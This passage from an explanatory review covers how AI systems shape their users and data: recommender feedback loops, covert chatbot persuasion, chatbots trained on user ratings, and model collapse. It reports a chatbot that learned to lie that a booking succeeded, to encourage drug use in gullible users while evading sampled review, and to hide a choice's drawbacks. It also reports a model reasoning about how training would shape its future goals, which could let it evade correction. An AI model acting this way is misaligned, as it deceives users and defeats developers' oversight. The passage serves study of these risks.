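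The campaign was meant to reduce harm, but it increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and people kept using the app more for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. It had little evidence of their interest because it rarely showed them such videos. The campaign supplied that evidence as training data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content.

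Because the platform assigned users at random, this is good evidence that the campaign backfired, but the reason is less clear. The recommender may have detected an interest that people already had, as Luo and colleagues argue, or the videos may have created a new one. Either could lead people to watch more celebrities afterwards, though changes in what the feed offered somewhat support the first explanation. The effect is surprisingly large for a campaign that boosted at most one video per person, and it would be useful to test whether it occurs on other platforms.

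A recommender that identifies people's existing interests is working as intended, even if they then stay up too late. If it changes those interests, their satisfaction is no longer a reliable sign that it serves them well. The experiment shows feedback between users and a recommender much more clearly than it shows a shift in preferences.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Chatbots might change people's opinions more directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

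Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to have a persuasive conversation.

AI can persuade people who engage with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems beat world championship debaters and other skilled persuaders, and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. The AI's main advantage was the amount of information it could produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

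The covert experiment is the better guide to how ordinary chatbot use might gradually alter opinions, and its result is reassuring. But people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so participants may have seen few of its arguments. The chatbot also followed a fixed instruction instead of learning which approach worked. A recommender can influence people differently, by changing what they see every day without arguing for anything.

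### Chatbots that learn from user ratings

Companies can train chatbots on users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the risks of this training with a small language model and simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried and failed to book a ticket. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

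In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use. The researchers gave some of them background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and had them reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Someone checking a random sample of its conversations could easily have missed the problem.

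In most of these cases, the chatbot exploits users as they already are. A third setting comes closer to auto-induced distributional shift, because the chatbot influenced what users did and therefore how they rated it later. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic, though smoking does give pleasure long before it causes cancer.

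Extra safety training hardly reduced the behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could make developers wrongly confident. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiments used a small model from 2024 and users the researchers had designed to be exploitable. They are therefore evidence that training on ratings can produce this behaviour, but they do not measure how common it is in chatbots that people use now.

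### Text and software left for later systems

AI systems also change the data their successors learn from. People publish text that language models have written, and developers later collect some of it as training data. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a niche-construction problem and cites Laland's work. It suggests that a model could become an accurate guide to a world that earlier models had partly made.

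The best-known danger is model collapse, in which quality and variety decline as each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's output. Rare content disappears first. If a phrase appears in one document in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. If a model trained on that sample never uses the phrase, a successor trained only on the model's writing can't recover it. A small population can lose a rare gene variant by chance in the same way.

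Developers can prevent this permanent loss by continuing to add text written by people, much as migrants can bring back a lost variant. Collapse is therefore a greater risk for models trained only on the output of other models than for those trained on a mixture of human and AI text. Models have kept improving as AI-written text has spread, so other advances have outweighed any damage from it so far.

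Software is another inherited environment. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as niche constructors like beavers and earthworms. Its examples include Claude Code, an agent that edits a program's code and later has to work with the result. AI also helps improve the equipment and software that developers use to train new models.

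The analogy is reasonable, but the paper relies on examples and doesn't measure whether agents work better in code that other agents have rebuilt. Researchers could test this by giving agents and human programmers the same tasks in both the original and the rebuilt code. If only the agents did better in the rebuilt code, the changes would have made the software suit AI without helping people, and perhaps made work harder for those who still had to read it.

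### A model that reasons about its own training

The programs in Krueger's tests exploited their influence without representing it. In October 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers such influence explicitly (Højmark and Newman 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). Højmark and Newman found this reasoning while reading records of routine tests. They had not tried to elicit it, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

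In some of these records, the model reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding how to act. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. Their best guess is that it developed from reasoning about how to earn rewards during training.

In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals intact, and pursue them after deployment. That would defeat the main method developers have for correcting a model. The report shows that this reasoning occurs occasionally, but not that it has changed the outcome of any training. Højmark and Newman recommend looking for it throughout training, because checking only the finished model may be too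 late.

### How AI differs from human niche construction

*Task Ecologies* and *Punctuated Equilibria* base their comparisons with niche construction on two real similarities. The first is feedback, since a system changes the conditions that later determine how well it performs. The second is something like ecological inheritance, since the text and code a model writes remain after developers replace it. Other companies' models inherit this material too, just as other animals can live by a beaver's pond.

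Some inheritance between models is more like cultural transmission. OpenAI intends its specification for model behavior to apply no more than three months ahead, but Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that choices made for today's models will strongly influence much later ones. People also pass on rules that outlast their original purpose. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) cites social norms and technical standards that become hard to replace, and adds that beliefs affect which information people later encounter and trust. For example, newspaper readers who avoided opposing views were narrowing their own information long before recommender systems existed.

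The following differences come from comparing the AI cases with those of food, smoking and fertility, not from either paper. One difference is whose interests the changes serve. A beaver benefits from its own dam, and a cook eats her own cassava. A recommender has no comparable stake in the changes it causes, but its owner does. The owner's interests only partly overlap with those of users, just as a food company's only partly overlap with those of its customers. For example, the owner of a video platform may earn more when users stay up late and lose sleep.

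Fitness also means something different for AI systems. An organism's fitness is its reproductive success, a standard nobody chose, whereas developers choose what an AI system has to do well and can change their minds. They could, for example, judge a recommender partly by whether its users sleep enough. In this respect, AI should be easier to correct than human biology, but developers first have to know which harm to measure and have a reason to reduce it.

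Correction also works differently, because retraining can quickly close the gap between a system and its data by making the system more accurate, whatever has happened to the people who supply the data. In the video example, retraining removes the average error entirely while people's viewing doubles from 10 minutes to 20. The system no longer lags behind its environment, but its users may be worse off. Retraining won't reveal any such harm, so the developer, an outside researcher, a regulator or the users themselves have to notice it.

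Users may find it hard to notice if their preferences have changed. People whose tastes have gradually adjusted to a feed may rate it highly instead of complaining or leaving. Their ratings then make the system look better the more it has changed them. Developers and researchers can detect this only by comparing users with similar non-users, and by continuing the comparison beyond the first few weeks.
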